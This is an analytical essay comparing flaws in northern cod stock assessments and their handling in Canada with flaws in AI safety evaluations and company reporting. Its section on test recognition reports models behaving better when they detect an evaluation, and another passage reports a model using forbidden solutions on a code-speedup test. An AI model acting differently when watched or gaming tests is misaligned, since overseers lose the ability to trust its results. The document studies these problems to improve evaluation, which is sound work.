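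A harm that nobody tests for adds nothing to the assessed risk, so gaps in coverage nearly always make a model look safer. The cod data had the same kind of gap because discards of small fish went unrecorded. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests. If developers don't publish them, readers can still check which of the harms named in a report have no test described there.

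### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects a test than it would in real use. Anthropic tried to measure this in Opus 4.6. Its researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one implying a test and one not, and subtracted one recording from the other to find four patterns associated with being tested. They then suppressed each pattern while the model worked. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful requests, to above the normal rates for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Suppressing the other three had much smaller effects. In three separate tests, including one on blackmail, misbehaviour stayed near zero throughout.

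This experiment could have missed part of the effect, because signs that the model recognized the blackmail test without saying so remained fairly common even after suppression. It could also have exaggerated the effect. Anthropic suggests that the model may spot misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, in which case it would ask this with real users too.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Altering the model's internal activity made it worse at telling tests from real use and raised the success rate of 200 attempts to get harmful answers by 7.5 percentage points. Random alterations of the same size had no such effect.

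Models increasingly comment on being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 made such comments far more often than earlier models, although the effects on its behaviour were modest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic over Opus 4.6 was also about whether test recognition had weakened the results.

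Test recognition usually makes a model look safer than it is, but it can also make a model look more dangerous. If a model attacks a system more readily because it thinks the system is simulated, a test will overstate how often the model would attack a real one. The evidence so far is more about how models behave than what they are able to do. When Anthropic suppressed test recognition in Opus 4.6, the model's scores on biology questions did not change significantly.

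A useful report includes how often the model's output mentioned being tested, and whether the model's behaviour changed when researchers suppressed its recognition of the test. A low rate of mentions is only mildly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The cod fishery has no counterpart to this, since fish do not respond to being assessed.

### Too little time and too few people

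Short tests can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one session out of 1,000. The chance of never seeing it in 500 test sessions is 0.999^500, or about 61%. If testers see no harm in n independent sessions, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 sessions without harm, the rate could still be about three in 1,000. If the public started a million similar sessions a day, that rate would produce about 3,000 harmful sessions daily.

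Testing before a release is often hurried. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to examine Opus 4.6's biological abilities. Anthropic's staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to test it. The company did not think this had caused a significant problem, but warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Different time limits can also distort comparisons between models. In the virology trial, people using Opus 4.6 wrote protocols that scored 0.52 on average, against 0.61 for people using the older Opus 4.5, so the newer model looked less dangerous. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the model.

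Small trials can also miss danger. Anthropic divided 20 biologists with doctorates into a group with a model and a group without, and asked them to devise new biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high, and Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. With so few people, only a large difference would have been significant. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, and anyone who claims "no difference" to show that the effect lies within a range agreed in advance to be harmless.

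A short AI test can mislead by chance, as the anomalous cod survey of 1986 did. It can err in either direction, but it is more likely to understate danger, because rare failures and slowly learned skills take time to appear. Reports should therefore state when the tests were run, how many runs and people they involved, and which version of the model was tested. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had run one expensive check on an unfinished version of Opus 4.6.

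### Staff surveys

Anthropic asked 16 of its employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the model's tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Several of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had used an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The headline result was that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into such a replacement.

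Asking for clarification was reasonable, but Anthropic describes no such follow-up with the other eleven, some of whom might have misread the question in the opposite direction. The cod assessors of 1987 checked their surveys in the same one-sided way.

Even careful answers can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced software developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI. METR (2025) was more confident in the finding that people are bad at estimating such effects than in the slowdown itself, which it suspected might not hold for later models.

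The slowdown seems to have ended. In a second experiment, begun in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. The ranges of error ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown. The true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason.

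People's own estimates remain much higher. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because AI led them to take on quick but unimportant tasks. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

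Researchers can measure the work instead of asking for opinions. METR (2026) used a language model to analyse 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff, and estimated that AI had made the recorded tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true benefit. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a cleaner experiment, in which participants worked on the same task with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because this result compares two models, it does not show how much AI helps compared with no AI.

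The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated AI, which would make it look closer to automating research than it was. Anthropic's survey could have erred the other way, because it concerned work the model had not yet done and Anthropic rechecked only the alarming answers. A report should therefore include the exact question, who chose the respondents, and the answers before any follow-up. The closest parallel in the cod fishery is the inshore fishermen. Their catches did fall but, according to Murphy and Shelton's figures, did not represent the whole stock.

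### Tests that overstate danger

Test tasks usually have clear instructions and an automatic check, but much real work has neither. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents' results drop substantially when assessors judge the whole piece of work instead of using automatic checks. In METR's November 2026 tests, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of those evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

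Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between AI's benchmark scores and its performance inside AI companies is enormous. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark scores imply that AI can complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios do not measure the size of the benchmarks' error, because they compare different sets of tasks and the benchmark lengths are partly extrapolated. Like METR's results, though, they suggest that benchmarks overstate what AI can do.

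Tests of dangerous abilities often leave out physical obstacles. Few of the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial completed the core tasks, even though they had models that did well on written virology tests. Vaccaro and colleagues note that red-team reports rarely show what the same person could have done with a web search, so these reports can also exaggerate what a model adds.

Scores can be too high for simpler reasons. Opus 4.6 got 99.8% on a mathematics competition, but Anthropic suspected that its training data had included the questions or answers. In two parts of a test on speeding up code, the model used forbidden solutions. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on running influence campaigns, but Anthropic cautioned that the test appeared saturated and used simulated conditions.

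Anthropic also deliberately makes its dangerous-capability tests more cautious by counting the best score from any version of the model, and often the best of 30 attempts. This offsets some of the weakness in elicitation, but nobody knows how much. Readers can check for such choices, and for whether a test left out a web-search comparison, human judgement of the finished work, or the physical steps.

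### Can tests show what a model cannot do?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can never establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. A model that succeeds at a task has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better scaffold, more training or a new way of using it. Testers have no principled way to know when they have reached the model's limit. For example, GPT-4 Turbo first exploited only 5% of a benchmark's memory flaws. With another team's scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several.

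Testers can train a model on a dangerous task to see how good it gets, but this requires examples, and there are none for an attack that no human has thought of. A model might also pick up a skill it lacked during testing from information it finds while working.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that, to guard against misuse by people, testers don't have to find the model's true limit, as long as they get more out of it than any attacker could. This is possible if testers can retrain the model and use versions without safety training, while attackers can reach only the protected version. Testers lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them, and they probably don't have it against a government with large resources. A model acting on its own is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no tester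 managed to draw out.

The best reply to their argument builds on this concession. A developer can claim that small groups using the protected model over the next six months are unlikely to get further with an attack than expert testers did with the unprotected one, and that monitoring would probably catch them if they did. This is narrower than claiming that the model can't help with an attack, and outsiders can check each part of it. The claim also expires before tools have improved very much.

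METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", although it found several of the supporting arguments weak. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is good evidence against frequent harms but much weaker evidence against harms that arise only in unusual conditions. It also comes too late to help prevent harm during training or internal use.

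Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests can't prove a model lacks an ability. Whether a bounded claim is good enough depends mostly on how much attackers' tools will improve during the period it covers. Developers can allow for improvement if a new scaffold typically doubles a score, as it did for Opus 4.6. But if a scaffold can raise a score fourteenfold, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo, allowing for that would mean counting almost any model as dangerous.

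## How findings are altered before they reach the decision maker

Scientists usually know the weak points of their own assessment. A minister or chief executive often doesn't, because they read a summary that other people have drafted, shortened and approved. Any of those people can leave out a doubt without changing the numbers. Hutchings and colleagues documented this in the Canadian fisheries department, partly from internal memoranda released under the country's access-to-information law. They were critics promoting a reform, and the department rejected most of what they wrote, so the memoranda are better evidence than the critics' conclusions.

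### The dissent of 1986

In 1986 inshore fishermen were catching few cod and blamed the offshore trawlers. Department staff in St. John's met in October and sent a list of questions about the stock to the scientific advisory committee that reviewed all the assessments. George Winters, who headed the region's work on herring-like fish, shellfish and marine mammals, wrote a short, irritable paper for the committee's meeting on 14 November.

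Winters argued that the assessors had overestimated the cod stock since 1977, mainly because they relied too much on trawler catch rates. He objected to their habit of taking a midpoint when catch rates and surveys disagreed. Nobody had examined whether both indicators were biased in the same direction, or whether only one was, in which case the assessors should discard it unless they could measure the bias. He also found that inshore catches tended to fall when the offshore fleet took a larger share of the stock. Other department scientists had blamed cold water for the poor inshore catches of 1985.

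The committee conceded Winters's main point about the past. It wrote that "annual population sizes since 1977 have been overestimated in previous assessments", and that catches at the target rate would have been 30% to 70% below those it had advised. But in its answer about the current stock, it called the level of uncertainty "not unusual" for cod and repeated the June 1986 assessment's prediction of growth for 1977 to 1987.

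The two answers could both be true, since a stock can be smaller than people thought and still be growing. But a committee that has just found a run of errors in one direction has good reason to suspect its latest estimate too. This committee corrected the old figures but not the new one. Its comparison with other cod stocks didn't help readers either, because it did not show how uncertain those assessments were.

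Accounts of what happened to Winters's paper differ. *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science in the Northern Cod Stock Collapse*, a master's report from Memorial University, says it was "filed away". Ransom Myers, a former department scientist, told a parliamentary committee that the laboratory's director had suppressed it (Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans, *FISH Committee Meeting*, 9 December 1997). But Hutchings and colleagues list it among the papers presented at the November meeting, so the reviewing scientists did see it. It was never published. While the department was dismissing an outside review as superficial, it did not tell the public that its own committee had reached much the same conclusion.

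The committee also asked for research on discarded fish, fishing effort and the sizes of fish each type of gear caught. Some of that work had still not been done in 1995.

### How the lowest option disappeared

The most cautious option was dropped from the advice for the 1991 quota before the Minister's advisers debated it. The scientists supplied the fishing mortalities of 0.20 and 0.40 in the table, and the others are rough estimates from the catch formula given earlier.

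| Step | Catches considered (tonnes) | Fishing mortality (F) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific committee lists the options | 100,000; 150,000; 170,000 | 0.20; 0.33; 0.40 | |
| Same committee gives its advice | 150,000; 170,000 | 0.33; 0.40 | Target rate called unnecessary for 1991 |
| Industry and government committee debates | 150,000; 170,000; 200,000 | 0.33; 0.40; 0.49 | Existing quota added |
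| Minister decides | 190,000 | 0.46 | |

Scientists removed the figure of 100,000 tonnes themselves, so no official had to censor it. The next committee then added a higher figure, which turned the scientists' highest option into the middle one. This made the Minister's choice look like a compromise, although it was higher than every option on the scientists' list.

The halfway option of 150,000 tonnes came from a rule the department adopted in 1988, after the fishing industry complained that sudden cuts were disruptive. A quota that moves halfway to the target catch each year gets close to it within a few years if the stock is steady, but may never get close if the stock is shrinking. Suppose the target catch starts at 100,000 tonnes and falls by a quarter each year, to 75,000 and then about 56,000. Starting from a quota of 200,000, the rule gives quotas of 150,000, 112,500 and about 84,000,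 each 50% above that year's target.

The lack of information on the risk of each option was partly deliberate. A former head of the department's science branch held that policy decisions belonged to the Minister, not public servants, and the scientific documents did not directly assess the options that managers and industry proposed. The principle is sound, but a scientist can estimate what a catch of 200,000 tonnes would do to the stock without recommending for or against it.

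William Doubleday, who directed fisheries science at the department's headquarters, defended the department in the Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans' *FISH Committee Meeting* (6 November 1997). He said that nobody in the United States or Europe published risk analyses with their assessments in the 1980s, and that one might as well criticise carmakers for not building minivans in the 1960s. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands modern probability tables from 1986, but it doesn't excuse leaving out what the scientists already knew. In 1989 they had one estimate of fishing mortality from the surveys and another, nearly half as large, from the catch rates, and they could have shown a minister both without any special method.

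### The two-year recovery

When the government closed the fishery in July 1992, its press release included a graph of the stock's projected recovery, with spawning biomass rising to as much as 600,000 tonnes by 1994, a level not seen since 1972. The government based the length of its income support for fishing workers on this two-year forecast.

In population biology, a population with growth rate r multiplies by e^r each year. Hutchings and colleagues calculated that the government's graph required an r of 0.80 to 1.10, so the spawning stock would have had to double or triple every year. Published scientific estimates, based on data available in 1992, ranged from 0.09 to 0.17. At those rates the stock would grow by 20% to 40% in two years, whereas the graph implied roughly a fivefold to ninefold increase. Only three of 20 North Atlantic cod stocks were thought capable of an r above 0.80,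 and fish in those stocks matured at two or three years old, compared with six or seven for northern cod.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters. Spawning biomass can briefly grow much faster than the population if many young fish are about to mature, and the assessments at the time showed large numbers of young cod. But the forecasters treated those numbers as exact and assumed that only 18% of the fish would die each year. Their two lines came from different models, and they didn't show the error in either one, though the labels "high" and "low" suggest a range of error.

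Hutchings later described how the graph got into the press release, relying on what the head of the department's cod research programme told him in 1997. Headquarters asked the Newfoundland scientists for their models' output, and two people familiar with such models turned it into a forecast. At a meeting in Ottawa shortly afterwards, scientists heavily criticised the forecast because nobody had reviewed it or consulted the Newfoundland office. They learned that it was too late to change the forecast because the Minister already had the graph in his briefing papers.

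This is one man's recollection, five years after the event. If it is accurate, nobody needed to overrule the scientists, because their objections arrived after the deadline. Hutchings mentions as a possible motive that ministers might have refused to fund income support for longer than two years. Even so, the workers and their towns were left to plan for a recovery that did not come.

### The edits and the reprimand of 1995

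By 1995 scientists were arguing about what had killed the cod, and the department was publishing summaries of the evidence for the public. A draft on the Gulf of St. Lawrence included a sentence stating that seals or environmental conditions were unlikely to explain the deaths of cod born in 1985 to 1987. The assistant deputy minister for science asked whether there was evidence for this, and whether it was "consistent with last year's statement on grey seals". The regional office deleted the sentence, although scientists had advised that the evidence supported it and that it should stay.

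Any good editor would ask the first question. The second is a poor test of a scientific claim, because new evidence should change last year's statement if that statement was wrong.

Doubleday replied that Hutchings and colleagues had quoted selectively. He said the department had clearly blamed overfishing and discarding in the published report, and that nobody who read the whole report could think it was blaming seals. He may well be right about the overall impression. But the edit removed a finding that ruled out the main explanations other than fishing, and readers could not know that the scientists had reached it.

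About half of the seven-page overview in the companion report for Newfoundland covered environmental explanations for the collapse. It included little more on fishing than a remark that some people strongly believed in that explanation. That August a department scientist told the *Globe and Mail* newspaper that the collapse had nothing to do with the environment or seals and was "simply overfishing". The department reprimanded him in writing for failing to offer "a balanced perspective" and for contradicting the Newfoundland report. It told him to respect its system of official spokespersons in future.

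Doubleday told the Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans that this was the only such reprimand he could find on file. He also argued that the scientist had misdescribed his own research, because the new paper the newspaper had interviewed him about contained no such conclusion. Of the 14 other papers that Hutchings and colleagues cited in the scientist's support, ten appeared a year or more after the reprimand. However, scientists had presented some of this work at the department's own assessment meeting in April 1995, so the publication dates matter less than they seem to.

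The scientist's statement was too strong. The department's current model attributes most of the cod deaths of the early 1990s to natural causes, and even those who dispute that model could not have ruled out environmental causes entirely in 1995. But the department's report was one-sided in the other direction, and nobody was reprimanded for that. If staff can be punished for contradicting the official summary, its errors will take longer to correct.

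### The quarrel of 1997

When Hutchings and colleagues published their criticism in June 1997, the department faxed news organisations across Canada a statement calling the criticism "science fiction". *Battle over fisheries policy*, an article from the Canadian university teachers' association (CAUT), describes what followed. The deputy minister complained to the journal's publisher of "tabloid journalism". Two senior officials, one of them Doubleday, sued Myers over remarks to a newspaper about suppressed research. The department sent its scientists a memorandum telling them not to discuss the affair with the media. Thirty-six scientists signed a letter calling for an end to political suppression.

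Doubleday published a fuller reply in the journal's next issue. Doubleday, who had once chaired the scientific committee, also testified that he had never been asked to change data or advice. The department had held regional meetings about the criticism that summer. In the reports he read, nobody reported interference with their own work, though some had heard rumours about others. In December, three department scientists told the Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans that they did not accept that the system was structurally flawed, but wanted it to be more open.

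Myers told the same hearing that officials had withheld warnings about other cod stocks from the industry and government committee. By his account, this delayed action by a year, during which boats took 70% of the remaining fish. He offered documents for some of his charges, but this one rests on his testimony.

The best evidence for the critics is an internal report from 1993, in which scientists in the department's Newfoundland science branch complained that the department was increasingly using their findings as "information of convenience". They also accused management of fostering deception in the way it presented science. Hutchings had not seen the report when he wrote the 1997 article, and he later explained that most interference leaves no written record. The department's own staff made these complaints four years before the public quarrel, so Doubleday's picture of a few selective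 quotations is hard to accept. The documents show that officials shaped summaries and public statements, but not that anyone ordered a scientist to falsify a stock estimate.

The department opened its assessment meetings to fishermen and university scientists in 1993, which removed some of the secrecy, but complaints continued. In *The weakening role of science in the management of groundfish*, Shelton (2007) found that the link between science and decisions had weakened over two decades, partly because managers wanted so much flexibility. In *Scientists Level New Critiques of Fisheries and Oceans Canada's Scientific Rigor*, Pynn describes a newer paper that makes similar charges of industry and political interference, with examples from fish farming in British Columbia.

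### Rechecking only the bad news

A set of assessments can become biased even if nobody edits a word and every analyst is honest. Suppose scientists assess 100 stocks, and by chance 50 of the estimates are too high and 50 too low. Reviewers send back the ten most pessimistic, all of which are too low. The analysts redo them fairly, and five come out too high and five too low. Now 55 of the 100 estimates are too high, because the review corrected some real errors among the low estimates but none among the high ones.

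Satterthwaite (2023), in *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science*, simulated two million fish stocks to see what happens when only the most pessimistic assessments are redone. He divided the error in each assessment into two parts. One part recurs every time anyone assesses that stock, for instance because everybody assumes the same wrong death rate. The other depends on choices made in a single assessment, and only this part changes when somebody redoes the work. If all the error is of the second kind, redoing the most pessimistic tenth of assessments makes the typical catch limit about 6% too high, and redoing the most pessimistic fifth makes it about 11% too high. An error of 6% is enough to cancel the smaller of the two safety reductions that managers on the US Pacific coast commonly apply to catch limits.

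These figures assume that reviewers can pick out exactly the assessments that are furthest below the truth. Reviewers who chose at random would cause no bias, and real reviewers are somewhere in between. The simulation also doesn't prove that the bias exists in practice. Satterthwaite cites two studies that compared successive assessments of the same stocks and found no bias, but such comparisons can easily miss it because the later assessments went through the same kind of review.

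Some evidence suggests that reviewers treat bad news differently. When scientists developed a quicker type of assessment for the Pacific coast, one proposal was to accept favourable results but not to declare a stock overfished based on unfavourable ones. A member of the council that manages the fishery later called it logical to give pessimistic assessments more attention. In Canada, people criticised the assessments as too pessimistic when catch rates rose after 1977, according to *Learning from History* (1996), a report by the FRCC, an advisory council on fish conservation. Satterthwaite notes that unexpectedly good results have sometimes faced extra scrutiny too.

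AI developers face the same problem. Testers have an obvious reason to look for a bug when a model scores above a danger threshold, but can move on when it scores below. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 was a small example. But testers also retry low scores with better tools and keep the highest result, which biases the results upward. Which effect is larger probably varies by test.

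Bias from rechecking can be avoided with little effort. In Satterthwaite's simulation, redoing the most surprising results caused no bias when they were redone whether they were high or low. He also recommends deciding what will justify a recheck before anyone sees the results. The fishery council for the US mid-Atlantic coast, for example, has its scientists reconsider their advice only if somebody finds new data or an error.

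### Inside an AI company

An AI developer's testers, editors and decision makers usually work for the same company, so a finding can change substantially before any outsider sees it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that the technology industry already has many of the conditions that preceded past disasters, including permanent rush and cultures of "no bad news". Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the fault that destroyed it, but nobody had put their knowledge together. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem in its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military aircraft, and pilots did not learn of important differences between the two. These cases show how warnings get lost in large organisations, but not how often this happens at AI companies, for which the evidence is a handful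 of disputes.

In one of the best-known cases, Google managers in 2020 told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's research on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She objected and lost her job, which Google called a resignation and she called a firing. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper fell below the company's standard because it ignored relevant work, including work on reducing the harms it described. That December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and that a manager had told researchers working on one paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone". An instruction about tone is harder to defend than a complaint about missing references, because it applies regardless of the evidence.

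OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its economic research in December 2025. *Wired* reported that an economist had left after telling colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. The magazine's sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to jobs. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects, and a spokesperson said the economic research had grown in scope. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the unpublished studies.

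Agreements that keep former staff quiet can hide even more, because people who leave are often the ones who disagreed. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, refused to sign. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents that contained similar provisions and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

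Some developers have made disagreement easier to see. When Anthropic published a trial report on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025, it also published a critical review by an internal team assigned to find weaknesses in the report's argument. Although an internal team can be too gentle, publishing the review let readers compare the report with the objections to it. Readers of the Canadian committee's 1986 advice could not make that kind of comparison.

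### What governments hear, and when

A company can also weaken a warning by delivering it late. According to *The New York Times*, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. The company told its staff and board that April but not the public or the police, reasoning that no customer data had been taken and that the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, warned the board that the company's security was too weak, and OpenAI dismissed him the following year. He linked his dismissal to the warning, but OpenAI denied the connection. In 2026, OpenAI again judged for itself how urgently outsiders needed to know, this time with a delay of nearly three months over the Medicare breach.

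California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, removes some of that judgement. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely, so a break-in that exposes files but hurts nobody might not qualify.

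Governments can also narrow the questions their own scientists ask. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In March *Wired* reported that new instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's research partners had dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the US commerce secretary renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of regulation imposed in the name of national security.

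Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, and both institutes kept testing models for serious dangers. None of this shows that a politician changed a test result. But when an institute reports no problem in an area, readers should check whether it was still assigned to look there.

### Protection for people who speak out

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than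 $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and report on it to their directors every quarter.

The EU's AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, from August 2026. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and no agreement can waive its protections. People can go straight to a public authority, but they can go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authority has failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

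Neither law would clearly have helped the Canadian scientist of 1995. He spoke to a newspaper, which SB 53 doesn't cover, and he was disputing an official interpretation of the evidence rather than reporting a breach of law. Winters would have had the same difficulty in 1986, since relying too heavily on trawler catch rates was a mistake but not an offence. Whistleblower laws work best when someone reports a concealed danger or a broken rule, so the assessment itself needs to include ordinary scientific disagreement.

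### Auditing an advice chain

An auditor can check for most of these problems with documents an organisation already has or could easily keep. SB 53 makes this a little easier in California. Developers may cut trade secrets and security details from the documents they must publish under the law, but they must keep the full text for five years.

1. Collect every version, from the assessors' first draft to the page that the decision maker read. Mark each change to a statement about danger or uncertainty as more reassuring, more alarming or neutral. If ten of 12 changes are reassuring, the chance of a split at least that lopsided in that direction is about one in 50 when edits are equally likely to go either way. Edits by one person are not independent, so this is a reason to ask questions and not a proof of bias.

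2. Ask whoever made each reassuring change what evidence supported it. Consistency with an earlier statement doesn't count as evidence.

3. Ask the assessors for their own estimates and ranges, separately and before they meet. Put the spread in the summary, along with any dissent, the reply to it, and the name of the person who replied.

4. Log each option with the names of those who proposed it, added it or dropped it, and their reasons. For the 1991 cod quota, the log would show the scientific committee dropping 100,000 tonnes and the next committee adding 200,000.

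5. Trace every forecast in the briefing to the people who made it and the people who reviewed it. If nobody reviewed it, take it out or label it as unreviewed, even if the briefing has already gone to the minister.

6. List the results that somebody sent back for rechecking, and count how many were unwelcome. If nearly all of them were, pick an equal number of welcome results and recheck those in the same way.

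## Rules that limit catches when estimates may be wrong

Even if the minister hears every doubt about a stock estimate, someone still has to use it to set a catch limit. Many fisheries now do this with a harvest control rule, a formula agreed in advance that converts the estimate into a permitted catch. Its main attraction is political. People argue about the formula before they know whose catch it will cut, so a bad year doesn't restart the argument. But the formula depends on the estimate, so if the estimate is wrong, the permitted catch will be too.

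### The three-zone rule

Canada's general rule is in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *A fishery decision-making framework incorporating the precautionary approach*. It uses the Critical, Cautious and Healthy Zones that now apply to northern cod. At or below the limit reference point, the fishing rate (F) is zero. In the Healthy Zone it can go up to a fixed maximum, which must not exceed the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch. In the Cautious Zone between them it rises with the biomass, B:

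F = maximum F × (B − limit) / (upper level − limit)

Where scientists know too little about a stock to set its own levels, the policy suggests 40% of BMSY for the limit and 80% for the upper level. Its example of the rule is a fictional stock with a limit of 100,000 tonnes, an upper level of 250,000 tonnes and a maximum F of 0.25. The catch calculations below leave out natural deaths and assume the fleet can catch all the fish in B.

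| Stock (tonnes) | Zone | Fishing mortality (F) | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | Critical | 0 | 0 |
| 130,000 | Cautious | 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 175,000 | Cautious | 0.125 | 20,600 |
| 250,000 | Healthy | 0.25 | 55,300 |
| 400,000 | Healthy | 0.25 | 88,500 |

If this stock shrinks by 30%, from 250,000 to 175,000 tonnes, the catch falls by 63%. The upper level has to be far enough above the limit to give managers time to notice a decline and their cuts time to take effect. Under the policy, the gap should be wider where scientists are less sure of the limit.

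The idea comes from the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, under which governments were to set limit and target levels for each stock and agree in advance what they would do as a stock approached its limit. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published guidance on putting this into practice. The agreement came into force in 2001. Canada adopted its three-zone policy in 2009, 17 years after it closed the cod fishery.

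The slope that cuts catches so quickly also magnifies errors in the stock estimate. Suppose the fictional stock is 150,000 tonnes, but the assessment puts it at 250,000, a 67% overestimate like the one in the 1987 cod assessment. With the correct estimate, the rule would allow an F of 0.083 and a catch of 12,000 tonnes. Instead it allows 55,300 tonnes, 4.6 times as much, which makes the actual F 0.46. With a fixed fishing rate, the same error would make the catch only 1.67 times as large as it should be.

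In practice the rule is looser than the formula, which is only a default for stocks without a rule of their own. Under the wider policy, catches in the Critical Zone should be kept at the "lowest possible level". An official told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that one could read this as zero, but that bycatch in other fisheries and the needs of Indigenous communities made zero unrealistic. Canadian law now requires a rebuilding plan when a stock falls to its limit, but under Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Guidelines for Implementing the Fish Stocks Provisions in the Fisheries Act*, this duty applies only to stocks listed in regulations.

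### Canada's "50 percent" rule

By contrast, the rule Canada adopted in 1988 moved the quota halfway to the target catch each year. The size of the stock affected the quota only through that target.

To compare the two rules, suppose the fictional stock shrinks by a fifth every year whatever the fleet does. The quota starts at 55,300 tonnes, and the target rate for the 50 percent rule stays at 0.25.

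| Year | Stock (tonnes) | Catch, three-zone rule | Share of stock | Catch, 50 percent rule | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 55,300 | 22% | 55,300 | 22% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 30,700 | 15% | 49,800 | 25% |
| 3 | 160,000 | 15,200 | 10% | 42,600 | 27% |
| 4 | 128,000 | 5,800 | 5% | 35,400 | 28% |

Under the 50 percent rule, the fleet takes a growing share of the fish, even though the rule looks responsible because it cuts the quota every year. By the fourth year, the fleet is catching six times as much as the three-zone rule would allow.

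Moving a quota only halfway to the new target catch can help when each year's estimate is too high or too low at random, because it averages out some of the noise and spares fishing crews cuts that scientists would reverse a year later. But if the old quota came from an overestimate, half of the excess carries over into the new quota. The 1988 quota of 266,000 tonnes came from an overestimate, and the new target catch for 1989 was 125,000 tonnes. Moving halfway would have set the quota at 195,500 tonnes, and the government chose 235,000.

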